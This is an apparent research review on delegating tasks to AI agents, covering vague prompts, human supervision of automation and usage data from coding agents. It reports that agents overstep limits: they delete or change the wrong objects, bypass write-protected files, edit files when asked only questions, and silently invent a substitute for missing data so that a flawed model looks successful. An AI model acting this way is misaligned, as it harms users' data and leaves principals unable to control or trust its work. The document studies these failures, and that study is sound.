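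Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests, so a run counts as unfinished even if the agent sensibly stopped to ask what the goal was. Huang, Li and colleagues estimate that answers would have raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 percent when the prompt left out the goal, but only from zero to 3.2 percent when it left out the constraints. The 95 percent figure also reflects how they built the tasks. They gave the agents tools that led to protected information or went beyond the task, and in the last version they deleted the rule against using those tools. Most everyday jobs give agents fewer opportunities to overstep, and agents would respect many unstated limits because nothing in the task leads them to do otherwise.

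Incomplete instructions also changed which model was best. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates with complete instructions but ranked fourth and fifth of the five models on average with the incomplete ones. A buyer who chooses an agent by its score on carefully written tasks may therefore choose the wrong one for people who write incomplete prompts.

### Damage from ordinary instructions

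People rarely think to state limits that seem obvious to them. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of someone asking an agent to delete old documents to free up space. The person doesn't mean to include current projects or files without a backup, but deleting the largest old files is the quickest way to follow the request literally.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, measured how often such requests lead agents to do damage. They studied routine software and server maintenance, where a wrong command can permanently delete something. They built 69 kinds of task from documented accidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of tools. One source was a 2017 incident in which GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, lost data from its main database. None of the requests was malicious.

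Each task came with 32 versions of the instruction, which varied three things:

- how clearly it stated the action, in four steps
- how precisely it identified the object to act on, from its full name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fitted several objects
- whether a mistake would stay in a contained area or spread through a shared, live system

That gives 69 × 32, or 2,208, prompts. Five combinations of model and software carried them out in sealed test environments, with no human approving their commands. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4. A program compared each environment before and after the run, and recorded whether the agent had changed the wrong object or done more than the task required.

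Agents overstepped in one of these ways in 27 to 46 percent of all runs, depending on the combination. This range shows how often an instruction from this set leads to damage. The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 55.8 to 67.8 percent, because it counts only the runs in which the agent took an action. That range is useful for judging how far to trust an agent that has acted.

Vagueness about the object did by far the most harm. Among runs in which the agent acted, 68 percent were entirely safe when the instruction named the object in full, but only 9 percent were when the description fitted several objects. No agent could have identified the right object from such a description, so the agents should not have acted, but they did in about 60 percent of these runs. Vague wording about the action mattered less, lowering the share of safe runs from 51 to 29 percent, because an agent that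 knows which object the user means can often infer what to do with it.

Agents were almost as likely to act when a mistake would spread (64.0 percent of runs) as when it would be contained (65.5 percent). The principal can't count on these agents to hesitate more before touching a live system, as a sensible employee would, and so has to guard against mistakes by naming the object or having the agent work on a copy.

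Two of the three models were small and cheap, and stronger models may be more careful. The instructions were also much vaguer on average than a competent engineer's would be, since three quarters of them did not fully identify the object.

### What a stated limit achieves

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts that were identical except for a paragraph on what the agent had permission to do, whereas Ji and colleagues varied how clear the request was. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish, some project files and an old-looking file with the only copy of the passwords for a live system.

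In 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, removing the paragraph raised the share of runs with an unauthorized action from 3.9 to 15.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and by about 17 percentage points for two other models. Qu and colleagues picked these scenarios by hand and regard the effect as an upper limit. In a larger set of 500 scenarios, where the style of the prompt and the contents of the folder also varied at random, the effect for one of those two models shrank from 17.1 to 2.6 points.

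The choice of software made a bigger difference. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code with its permission checks switched off, and in 1.1 percent of runs in OpenHands, which stops to ask before it continues. A tool that asks may prevent more damage than carefully written limits do.

A rule can be much more effective when it forbids exactly what the agent is about to do. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had a language model take the user's place and continue 100 real coding sessions. The simulated user then requested a change that required editing a write-protected file. Three current models bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. An agent could reasonably take the protection for a fault, so this is less serious than it sounds. When the project's instructions said not to alter protected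 files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro did not bypass the protection in any session, while Kimi K3 still did in 13.

The principal has to foresee the problem to write that rule, and agents do many small things that few people would think to forbid. In another of Lim and Neo's tests, the user only asked questions, such as why a piece of code was slow, but the agents edited files in 6 to 31 of 100 sessions. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) reports that coding agents left behind test scripts or drafts that nobody had requested in up to 79 percent of runs on some tasks, and changed unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of runs on others. These are the worst rates it found, and a stray draft does little harm, but a complete list of prohibitions would have to cover even behaviors like these.

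### Simulated users and artificial omissions

Most of these tests replace the principal with a program that is an unusually good partner. Laban and colleagues think real conversations probably go worse than their simulated ones, because their simulated user never changes the subject or misremembers a fact, and by the end it has always supplied everything the model needs. But it also releases one fact per message, which few people do, so the test may be too harsh. Checks against real people give reason for caution. For example, the simulated patients of Bean and colleagues did better than the real participants.

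Tests can also simulate the remedy for a poor prompt. In *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026) report that vague prompts cut performance by up to 95.3 percent. They had a language model write the improved prompts, and the model could see the correct answer as it wrote them.

Simulated users are also too similar to show differences in skill. The students in StudentEval were real people and did differ, but they were all beginners, and they didn't have to work out what they wanted because the test cases already defined it.

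The choice of what to leave out is artificial too. Yang and colleagues dropped requirements in rotation, whereas people tend to drop what seems obvious to them. The model may be able to infer what people leave out, or may have no way to, so artificial omissions could hurt results more or less than real ones, on average.

Above all, the tests don't show how often people leave things out. If omissions don't affect one another, what a person loses through them is

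expected loss = sum over all requirements of (chance of leaving it out × cost of leaving it out)

Tests that degrade a prompt measure how much a mistake lowers success, but skilled and unskilled delegators differ mostly in how often they make the mistake. In AM-Bench, leaving out the constraints lowered success by 76.5 points. On tasks like those, someone who forgot the constraints one time in twenty would lose about 4 points on average, compared with about 38 for someone who forgot them half the time.

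## Experiments on supervising and checking automated work

In experiments that compare prompts, a program or an expert grader decides whether the result is acceptable. In ordinary use, the person who delegated the task has to decide, often without knowing what a correct result looks like. Psychologists and engineers studied people in much the same position for decades before language models existed, including pilots supervising autopilots and plant operators supervising the computers that run industrial processes.

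### The irony of supervising a better worker

An operator in an automated plant is left with two jobs, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes both jobs harder.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth past the target. After a long spell of only watching, the expert may perform like a beginner, and must take over when something has already gone wrong. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

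Monitoring an automated system is also difficult. According to vigilance research that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious irony is that a company installs a computer because it controls the process better than the operator does, then asks the operator to judge whether the computer is working properly. Bainbridge calls this an impossible task, because the computer makes decisions faster, and based on more factors, than anyone can follow. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable overall.

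Someone who delegates to an AI agent can still check part of the work. The nursery owner can't judge whether the agent's matching code is sound, but the owner knows far better than the agent which customers are father and son. A principal who checks well will spend the time on the parts they can judge.

Two of Bainbridge's remedies concern the design of the machine. If people have to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, it should make them by methods and at a speed that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. It should also fail obviously, because automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. Bainbridge also describes an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

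### Too much trust and too little

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite mistakes in using automation. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it badly or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew didn't intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the controllers' potential benefit.

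Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse largely to false alarms, which designers tend to underestimate because they forget how rare the real problem is. Suppose the nursery's agent makes 900 merges, nine of them wrong, and flags as doubtful eight of the bad merges and a tenth of the good ones. Then 89 of the owner's 97 flags are false. An owner who finds eleven good merges for every bad one may well stop checking the flags. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that asks permission for every step.

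Researchers use the term complacency for a form of misuse in which people stop watching automation closely enough to notice when it fails. In many of the experiments, participants do some tasks by hand while a machine does another, and the machine works well for a long time before it fails. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concludes that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. This is the usual situation with an AI agent, because people mostly delegate a job so that they can do something else.

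### What more automation does when it fails

In a meta-analysis that Jamieson and Skraaning discuss, Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counts as more automated if it does more of the work itself, or if it chooses and carries out actions rather than only gathering and interpreting information. Onnasch and colleagues ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and by how well people performed with them, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings.

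While the automation worked, people with more of it tended to perform better (an average correlation of 0.51). When it failed and people had to do the task by hand, those who had relied on more automation tended to do worse (−0.34). They also tended to know less about what was going on (−0.29). Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall further.

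The effect was strongest in the experiments that compared a machine that only interprets information with one that also chooses the action, as an AI agent does. In those experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. The second figure appears to come from only two experiments, with correlations of −0.82 and −1. Because the method uses ranks, a correlation of −1 means only that performance fell with every increase in automation, perhaps by a little.

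Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict how people will perform in real work of any complexity, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones don't.

### Interfaces built for delegating

If handing over decisions leaves people less able to step in, one answer is to let them choose how much to hand over each time. Engineers working on military drones developed this idea long before language-model agents existed. Miller's *Delegation Architectures* distinguishes five ways a supervisor can instruct a subordinate, each of which places a duty on the subordinate. The table adds an example of each from the nursery.

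| What the supervisor gives | What the subordinate must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A goal | Achieve it by any available means, or report that it can't | One catalogue for each household |
| A full or partial plan | Follow the steps regardless of the outcome, or report that it can't | Merge exact matches, then mark shared addresses, then archive old customers |
| Things to avoid | Avoid them, or report that it can't | Delete nothing |
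| Things to include | Include them, or report that it can't | Produce a list of every merge |
| A policy on which outcomes are better or worse | Choose whatever scores best under the policy | Sending a second catalogue is better than losing a customer |

The nursery owner's longer instruction had examples of the first four but no policy. A policy covers cases nobody foresaw. An agent told that a wrong merge was much worse than a missed one could have kept the father and son separate, even though no rule mentioned them.

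Miller's Playbook, a prototype for planning drone missions, is modeled on how a sports coach calls a play. The user picks a mission, such as putting an enemy airfield out of action, and names a target, a home base and two meeting points. The user can leave the other details to the planning software or specify some of them, such as whether the aircraft fly in formation. Five selections can be enough to produce a complete plan for several aircraft. If the target is too far away for the fuel on board, the software reports that no workable plan exists.

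Miller and Parasuraman argue in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* that delegation requires the user and the software to share a model of the task. Both must know, for example, that flying to the target begins with a take-off. They expected flexible delegation to improve users' awareness of the situation, balance their workload and raise performance. Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005) tested the idea in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, using RoboFlag, a game in which one person supervises several robots, and found that performance improved.

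Someone who writes a prompt can also choose the level of detail, and can use all five kinds of instruction in one paragraph. But the person and the language model have no explicit shared model of the task, and usually no software checks that the instruction is feasible before work begins. The RoboFlag result therefore supports letting people choose how much to specify, although it is weaker evidence that they will choose well with only an empty text box.

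### Knowing what you don't know

To delegate well, people need to know which parts of a job they would do better than the machine. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) summarises experiments by Fügener and colleagues (2022) that compared people delegating to an AI with an AI delegating to people. The AI delegated efficiently because it could assess its own knowledge, but people misjudged theirs and delegated poorly.

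A made-up example shows why this matters. Suppose a person has to classify a set of pictures. The person is right 90 percent of the time on half of them and 55 percent of the time on the other half, while an AI is right 75 percent of the time on both halves. Someone who can tell the halves apart can keep the first, hand over the second and get 82.5 percent right overall. Someone who feels equally sure about every picture can't divide them this way, and gets 72.5 percent by keeping everything or 75 percent by handing everything over. The two people are equally good at classifying pictures and have the same AI, so they differ only in how well calibrated their confidence is.

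*The ABCs of Who Benefits From Working With AI* (2026), by Caplin, Deming and colleagues, measured how calibration affects the benefit people get from AI. According to INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026), 732 participants judged from photographs whether people were over 21, with and without AI help. The help raised accuracy by nearly 7 percentage points on average. Low-ability participants gained more than high-ability ones, and at any given level of ability, better-calibrated participants gained more. People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points, while people who were good at it but poorly calibrated gained the least.

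The people with the most to gain from the AI also tended to be the worst judges of their own skill. AI assistance narrowed the gap between the top and bottom performers by 34 percent, compared with 61 percent in a simulation where everyone was perfectly calibrated.

The second of these figures depends on the simulation, because Caplin, Deming and colleagues didn't assign people to be well or badly calibrated. Well-calibrated people may also be more careful, which might account for some of their gain. The task is also very simple, with one yes-or-no judgement at a time. A person who delegates a whole project to an agent makes many such judgements at once, and may not know that some parts of the work exist.

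Yao also describes a study by Fügener and colleagues (2021), in which AI advice made each person more accurate but made people's answers more alike. As a result, groups that used AI were far less effective than groups that didn't. If that holds for agents, a colleague's review is a weaker check when the colleague has consulted the same AI.

### Twenty professionals and one hidden flaw

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company delegate a whole project to an agent. The participants thought aloud while they worked. Each had 30 minutes and the same agent, GitHub Copilot running Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task, which came from a real hiring test for data scientists, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave and write it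 up in a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text.

The data for the task described how employees worked but didn't record who had left, and the written brief mentioned this gap. When Ma and colleagues simply gave the brief to an agent, it invented a substitute for the missing record. It might, for example, define a leaver as someone who attends few meetings and sends few messages, and then use meetings and messages to predict who is a leaver. Such a model is right more than 90 percent of the time because it makes its predictions from the same data that was used to define a leaver.

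Of the 15 participants who trained a model, 11 had this flaw in their notebook, and none of the 11 noticed it. The flaw was nearly as common among the experts in this group (four of six) as among the novices (seven of nine). Only two participants, both data scientists, recognised the problem or deliberately avoided it.

People who left more of the decisions to the agent finished more of the task but understood the work less well afterwards. On a five-level scale of how much the human stayed in charge, human involvement had a correlation of −0.59 with how complete the notebook was and 0.73 with understanding. The way people started also made a large difference.

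| How the participant began | Participants | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the brief into the agent | 9 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and broke the task into parts | 5 | 18% | 65% |

Four of the five people in the bottom row were experts. Experts more often gave up completeness to examine what the agent was doing. Two of the eight experts produced code that ran from start to finish with example results, compared with six of the twelve novices.

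Ma and colleagues conclude that people who delegated more were also more likely to produce invalid solutions, but the evidence for this is weaker. Experts' notebooks scored 59 percent for validity and novices' 50. People who understood their work well scored 62 percent and the rest 51, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The scoring also favours unfinished work, because graders skipped any item that a notebook hadn't reached, so someone who never trained a model couldn't lose marks for training it badly. The time limit probably also exaggerates the conflict between finishing the work and understanding it, since real applicants had several days.

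The evidence is clearer on which kinds of checking failed. One novice asked an agent whether the work included everything in the brief, and another had agents criticise each other. Both notebooks were complete, but neither check revealed the flaw. Two other novices read the agent's output at length, but their notebooks scored only 38 percent for validity. The language model that helped with the grading also sometimes missed the flaw, and the human graders had to correct it.

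Over-reliance on AI can't be the whole explanation, because people made the same kind of mistake without an agent. In a later exercise, participants looked for errors that Ma and colleagues had planted in someone else's analysis. Most people caught errors they could see in the text, and 70 percent noticed that the analysis had wrongly left out people who didn't use the software in question. But nobody noticed that a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, was described as a real negative relationship, an error they could catch only by comparing the statement with the number behind it.

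People also misjudged how closely they supervised the agent. Before the session, they had rated their usual involvement on the same five-level scale. Seven of the twelve novices were less involved than they had said, and none was more involved. Experts' ratings were about right on average. Some of this gap may come from the unfamiliar task, since people had rated their involvement in normal work. People who trusted the agent more finished the session more confident in the result, but their notebooks were no better.

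### Reviewing the agent's plan

Most of these professionals had nothing to check until the agent had done a good deal of work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether involving people earlier helps. Its 248 participants used an assistant running GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated everyday errands. The assistant wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out. The researchers randomly assigned people to edit the plan, approve or correct each step as the assistant carried it out, do both, or do neither.

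Three of the six plans were flawed, and people hardly noticed. Among those who saw the plans but couldn't edit them, an average of about 87 percent trusted the flawed plans, and about the same share trusted the sound ones. The researchers scored people's trust as correct if they trusted a sound plan or distrusted a flawed one. The average score was 0.50, the same as someone would get by trusting every plan without reading it.

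The quality of a plan didn't always determine the result, so trusting a flawed plan wasn't always a mistake. The plan for paying a credit card bill had a fault, but the assistant still got the right result 78 percent of the time. The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The table shows how often each errand ended correctly.

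| Errand | Plan | No involvement | Edited the plan | Supervised the steps | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
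| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages don't differ significantly, because involvement helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Editing helped with the currency exchange, where the plan had put two transactions in one step although the assistant could carry out only one action per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, but only about one editor in eight or nine ended up with the right result. With the alarms, the plan was already right and people's edits made it worse, since an assistant that gets 95 percent right leaves a supervisor much more room to introduce errors than to fix them.

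Supervising the steps helped most with the trip, where people could compare the itinerary with the request and see that it was wrong. Similarly, the 20 professionals were better at spotting errors visible on the page than errors they had to work out.

The true effect of editing is probably somewhat worse than the table suggests, because He and colleagues excluded four people who produced more than three low-quality plans. Taking part in both stages also increased people's workload. Self-rated experience with language models was unrelated to how often errands ended correctly. People with more experience with automatic assistants trusted the assistant more and were slightly worse at telling whether it had done the job correctly.

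GPT-3.5-turbo was already an old model in 2025, and a current agent would make far fewer of these mistakes. Harmful editing is therefore a greater concern, because more of the plans people review will be right. The effort of reviewing is also harder to justify, because in Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi's model checking is less beneficial when there are fewer errors to find.

### Risky actions

A sensible supervisor would check most closely where a mistake would do the most damage, or do those actions themselves. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating or Doing?*, looked for this behavior in an experiment with 73 students who managed a website's users and posts. The 16 tasks involved reading, creating, changing or deleting records. One group worked by hand, another could also use an AI assistant, and a third was told to use the assistant as much as possible.

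Students didn't avoid the assistant when they had to delete something. They sent it an average of 0.39 messages per deletion, the same as for reading a record, and 0.25 for changing one, but these differences weren't statistically significant. Use of the assistant depended much more on the student than on the kind of task. Differences between students accounted for about half of the variation in use, even after Dizon and colleagues allowed for the instructions the students had received. Using the assistant reduced the number of clicks but didn't measurably reduce the time taken.

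Dizon and colleagues acknowledge that counting messages is a rough measure. It would miss someone who might handle a deletion by writing a more careful request and then looking at the result. Deleting a post from a practice website also has no consequences for the student. Still, the finding is worrying alongside that of Ji and colleagues, whose agents were almost as willing to act when a mistake would spread through a live system as when it would be contained. If neither the person nor the agent slows down before a dangerous step, the software has to make them slow down.

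People do object when an agent acts without asking, though sometimes only afterwards. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 students used a general-purpose agent called OpenClaw for five tasks, including sending an email. Most thought the email was adequate or good, but all 20 named the lack of a confirmation step as the riskiest part of the task. Someone who checks an email only after the agent has sent it can't take it back.

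### From the control room to the agent

Of the older findings, Bainbridge's impossible task has the most direct support in experiments with agents. The professionals who couldn't have built the model themselves couldn't tell that it was meaningless, and most of the experts who could have built it didn't look closely enough. The experiments with agents also found over-reliance, although its cause may be different. In the classic experiments, people grow complacent because a machine has worked well for a long time. The participants in the study by He and colleagues had no such history with the assistant, and half of the plans they saw were flawed. They seem to have trusted the plans because the plans looked plausible.

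The half-hour limit on attention has not yet been shown to apply to supervising agents. It comes from studies of people watching displays for rare signals, whereas a principal more often reads a finished piece of work when they choose. The limit might apply to someone who watches an agent's steps all afternoon, but the experiments with agents were too short to test this.

The lumberjack effect is also a suggestive analogy. The professionals who delegated the most finished the most and understood the least, which resembles the pattern in the 18 older experiments. But those experiments measured how well people took over a task after the automation had broken down, and Ma and colleagues didn't ask anyone to take over and repair the agent's notebook. A pilot may have only seconds to act when the autopilot fails, while the nursery owner can restore the copy of the database and start again if somebody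 notices the mistake. The slower loss of skill that Bainbridge feared would take months or years to appear, so a single session couldn't show it.

### What the agent leaves out of its report

Many people check the agent's report rather than the work. One data scientist whom Ma and colleagues observed said that in daily work they no longer look at the code or its output and "just look at the summaries". The report then serves as the control panel, and the principal can't respond to a problem it doesn't mention.

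If an agent reported everything it did, reading the report would take as long as doing the job. A NASA presentation proposes transparency as a way to reduce the harm from automation failures without losing the benefits, and raises the question of whether this would have any drawbacks. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argues that automation can't save people mental effort if they have to be aware of everything it does, and that what it tells them should depend on what they delegated. In four of Miller's five kinds of delegation, all except policy, a subordinate that can't carry out an instruction must report that. That report is the minimum a principal needs, because the work is likely to be wrong or incomplete where the agent met an obstacle.

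An agent may work around an obstacle so smoothly that the principal doesn't notice the obstacle. In the hiring task, the data didn't record who had left, so the agent made up a substitute, and the resulting model showed an accuracy of more than 90 percent. Bainbridge wanted machines to fail obviously, but this failure looked like success. Although the brief mentioned the missing information, eight of the 20 participants couldn't say after the session whether the data recorded who had left.

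Suppose the nursery keeps customers' requests not to receive marketing in a separate file, and the agent can't find it. The agent merges the records anyway and reports 900 merges. Both of the owner's checks pass, because the number of orders hasn't changed and the list of merges looks fine, but neither check can show that the agent never saw the file.

The owner could ask in one sentence for a list of everything the agent couldn't open or finish, but they would first have to think of the problem.

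## Records of real use and users' own reports

Experiments can measure how much harm a missing constraint or a careless check does, but they reveal little about how often people make such mistakes in their own work. Companies that run AI agents keep records of what people ask for, and users describe their experiences in surveys and on internet forums. Both kinds of evidence concern real tasks, but people choose these tasks themselves, so those who delegate differently may also be doing different work.

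### Who succeeds with a coding agent

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read and classify the transcripts, then analysed the classifications.

In a typical session, the user wrote about four prompts, and Claude took about ten actions in response to each. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. Users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what would count as finished, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Users of this agent therefore still do most of the specifying, and how well they do it can vary a lot.

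Claude also rated each user's expertise at the task, rather than their general expertise, on a five-point scale from novice to expert. It looked at how precisely the user gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. In Anthropic's examples, a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language is a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and catch the case it mishandles.

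A session counted as a verified success only if a model classified the user's aim as achieved and the transcript contained at least one concrete sign of it, such as passing tests or a commit (a saved change to the project). A session counted as having hit trouble if the transcript contained clear evidence of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
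|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Failure after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (all other levels) |

Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels, so a working grasp of the task seems to bring most of the benefit. Anthropic describes the sessions in the last row as abandoned. Novices failed outright in about 40 percent of their troubled sessions, and nearly half of those failures left no code. Intermediate and expert users did so in about 20 percent of theirs, and a quarter to a third of those failures left no code.

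### Expertise or skill at delegating?

The results are better evidence about how people direct an agent than about what they know, although Anthropic interprets the rating as knowledge of the subject and concludes that command of a domain matters more than the ability to write code. The three signals are close to a definition of delegation skill, since giving precise directions is specification, and asking for verification and correcting the agent are both forms of checking. The nursery owner has known the customers for fifteen years, yet a model that read only "Clean up our customer database" would have little reason to rate the owner above novice. It would probably give a much higher rating after reading the longer instruction, although the owner's knowledge of the business would be the same.

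A more serious problem is that the models inferred both expertise and success from the same transcripts. If Claude misunderstands a reasonable request and the session goes badly, the user may look vague. When a session goes well, Claude has no reason to correct the user, who then looks more expert.

Roughly 28 percent of all sessions reached verified success, compared with 15 percent of novices' sessions. For this bias alone to explain the novices' lower rate, Claude would have to be 2.2 times as likely to call somebody a novice after a session without verified success as after one with it. That would be a large bias, so at least some of the gap is probably real. The finding also agrees with CollabSkill, where graders marked the finished files and people who gave more direction tended to score higher.

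The researchers could improve the method by having Claude rate only the opening prompt, before there is any result to influence the rating. Or they could use a person's rating in one session to predict success in their next, but this would require following the same people for longer, because the sample averages only 1.7 sessions per person.

Experts may also succeed more often because they do different work. Anthropic therefore compared sessions that involved the same kind of work on the same subject, in the same month and in the same band of estimated value. It also compared software professionals only with each other, and did the same for everyone else. Such adjustments can greatly change the size of a gap. Before any adjustment, an expert's prompt led to 2.4 times as many actions and 5.3 times as much text as a novice's. After Anthropic adjusted for similar factors and for the model,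 each step up the scale added 9 percent to the actions and 13 percent to the text. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that is 1.4 times as many actions and 1.6 times as much text.

The success rates in the table are already adjusted, but several confounders remain. Anthropic estimated a task's value from what a freelancer would charge for it, and two jobs at the same price can differ a lot in difficulty. The adjustments to the success rates don't account for which model was used, and experts may use stronger models. Patience and free time could also make people both more precise and more successful. Comparing the same person's sessions on familiar and unfamiliar tasks would control for fixed traits like patience.

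Experts may also leave more evidence of success. A professional project usually has tests and a commit history, whereas a beginner may close the window once a script works. Among sessions with at least partial success, 19 percent of novices' sessions reached the verified standard, compared with about a third of intermediate and expert users' sessions. Some of that difference may reflect working habits rather than the quality of the result.

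Occupation made much less difference than the expertise rating. In sessions that produced code, software professionals reached verified success 34 percent of the time and everyone else 29 percent. With partial successes included, the figures were 89 and 88 percent. The ten largest occupational groups all came within seven points of the software professionals, and managers did slightly better than the software professionals. Managers may be good at directing an agent because they direct people, but Anthropic notes that they may also be more likely to confirm in writing that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

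Success rates rose in both groups over the seven months, but the five-point gap stayed the same. Better models and tools had not yet made a software background matter less, although seven months is a short time.

### How experienced users supervise

People seem to change how they check an agent's work as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and people with about 750 did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns (the work Claude does in response to one prompt), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic attributes this to new users approving each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

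That is plausible, but interruptions could rise for other reasons. Users who have switched approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also set longer jobs, which leave more time for an interruption in each turn. They are also unusually heavy users. The analysis covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions when Anthropic published it in February had averaged about five a day. Most importantly, the figures don't show whether the interruptions caught mistakes.

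The reasons for stopping are more informative about delegation. In 32 percent of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and some of that context could have gone into the original instruction. Users changed the requirements in only 5 percent. On complex tasks, Claude paused to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. About one in eight of Claude's stops was to clarify a vague or incomplete request. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 percent, was to offer a choice between approaches, and even a careful user might not have foreseen that choice.

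Users approved 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests but rejected 39 percent of its proposed plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The announcement said that from August 2026, new sessions on most subscriptions would by default no longer ask users to approve each action.

Giving good instructions and checking the result do not always go together. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used a model to look for eleven behaviours in 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026. When a conversation produced something like a document or a piece of code, users were more likely than in other conversations to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), specify a format (14.5 points) and provide examples (13.4 points). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or question the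 AI's reasoning (3.1 points).

One possible reason is that finished-looking work discourages questions. Users may also have tested the code or shown the document to a colleague outside the conversation, where Anthropic couldn't see it. Or better instructions may have made checking less worthwhile, as the formal models suggest.

Anthropic puts more weight on a different pattern. In 86 percent of the conversations, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one, and those conversations contained an average of 2.67 of the other behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. But people have more opportunities to do everything on the list in a longer conversation, so persistence may not make them more careful. The sample also left out conversations with only one exchange, which excluded everyone who took the first answer and left. Because the index records behaviours and not results,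 it can't show that people who score highly get better work from the AI.

### Junior staff compared with AI working alone

*Shaping Early-Career Success in the Age of AI*, from the McCombs School of Business at the University of Texas, describes a field study of 523 junior professionals that the school ran with the accounting firm KPMG. The participants used an AI agent to do work that closely resembled client work in their own area. The researchers compared each person's result with what agents had already produced on the same work with no human involved.

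Of the participants, 50.1 percent beat the AI working alone, 25.8 percent did about as well and 24.1 percent did worse. This baseline makes the results easier to interpret than plain scores because it shows what the agent would have achieved without them. However, the university's account doesn't specify who scored the work, what criteria they used or how close to the baseline a result had to be to count as comparable. A looser definition of comparable would have put more people in the middle group.

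Twice as many of these employees were above the baseline as below it. If people had made no difference on average, we would expect the numbers to be about equal, so these employees seem to have added something, whereas the CollabSkill freelancers on average added almost nothing.

Employees who did worse than the AI had scored just as high on critical thinking, domain knowledge and AI literacy as those who beat it, according to the trade publication HR Dive. The middle group scored lowest on all the basic skills and mostly accepted what the agent produced, so their results were close to the agent's own. The other two groups intervened more. Employees who beat the AI framed the problem for it and refined the results over several rounds. Those who did worse than the AI also criticised its output, but often pursued irrelevant issues or steered it in the wrong direction.

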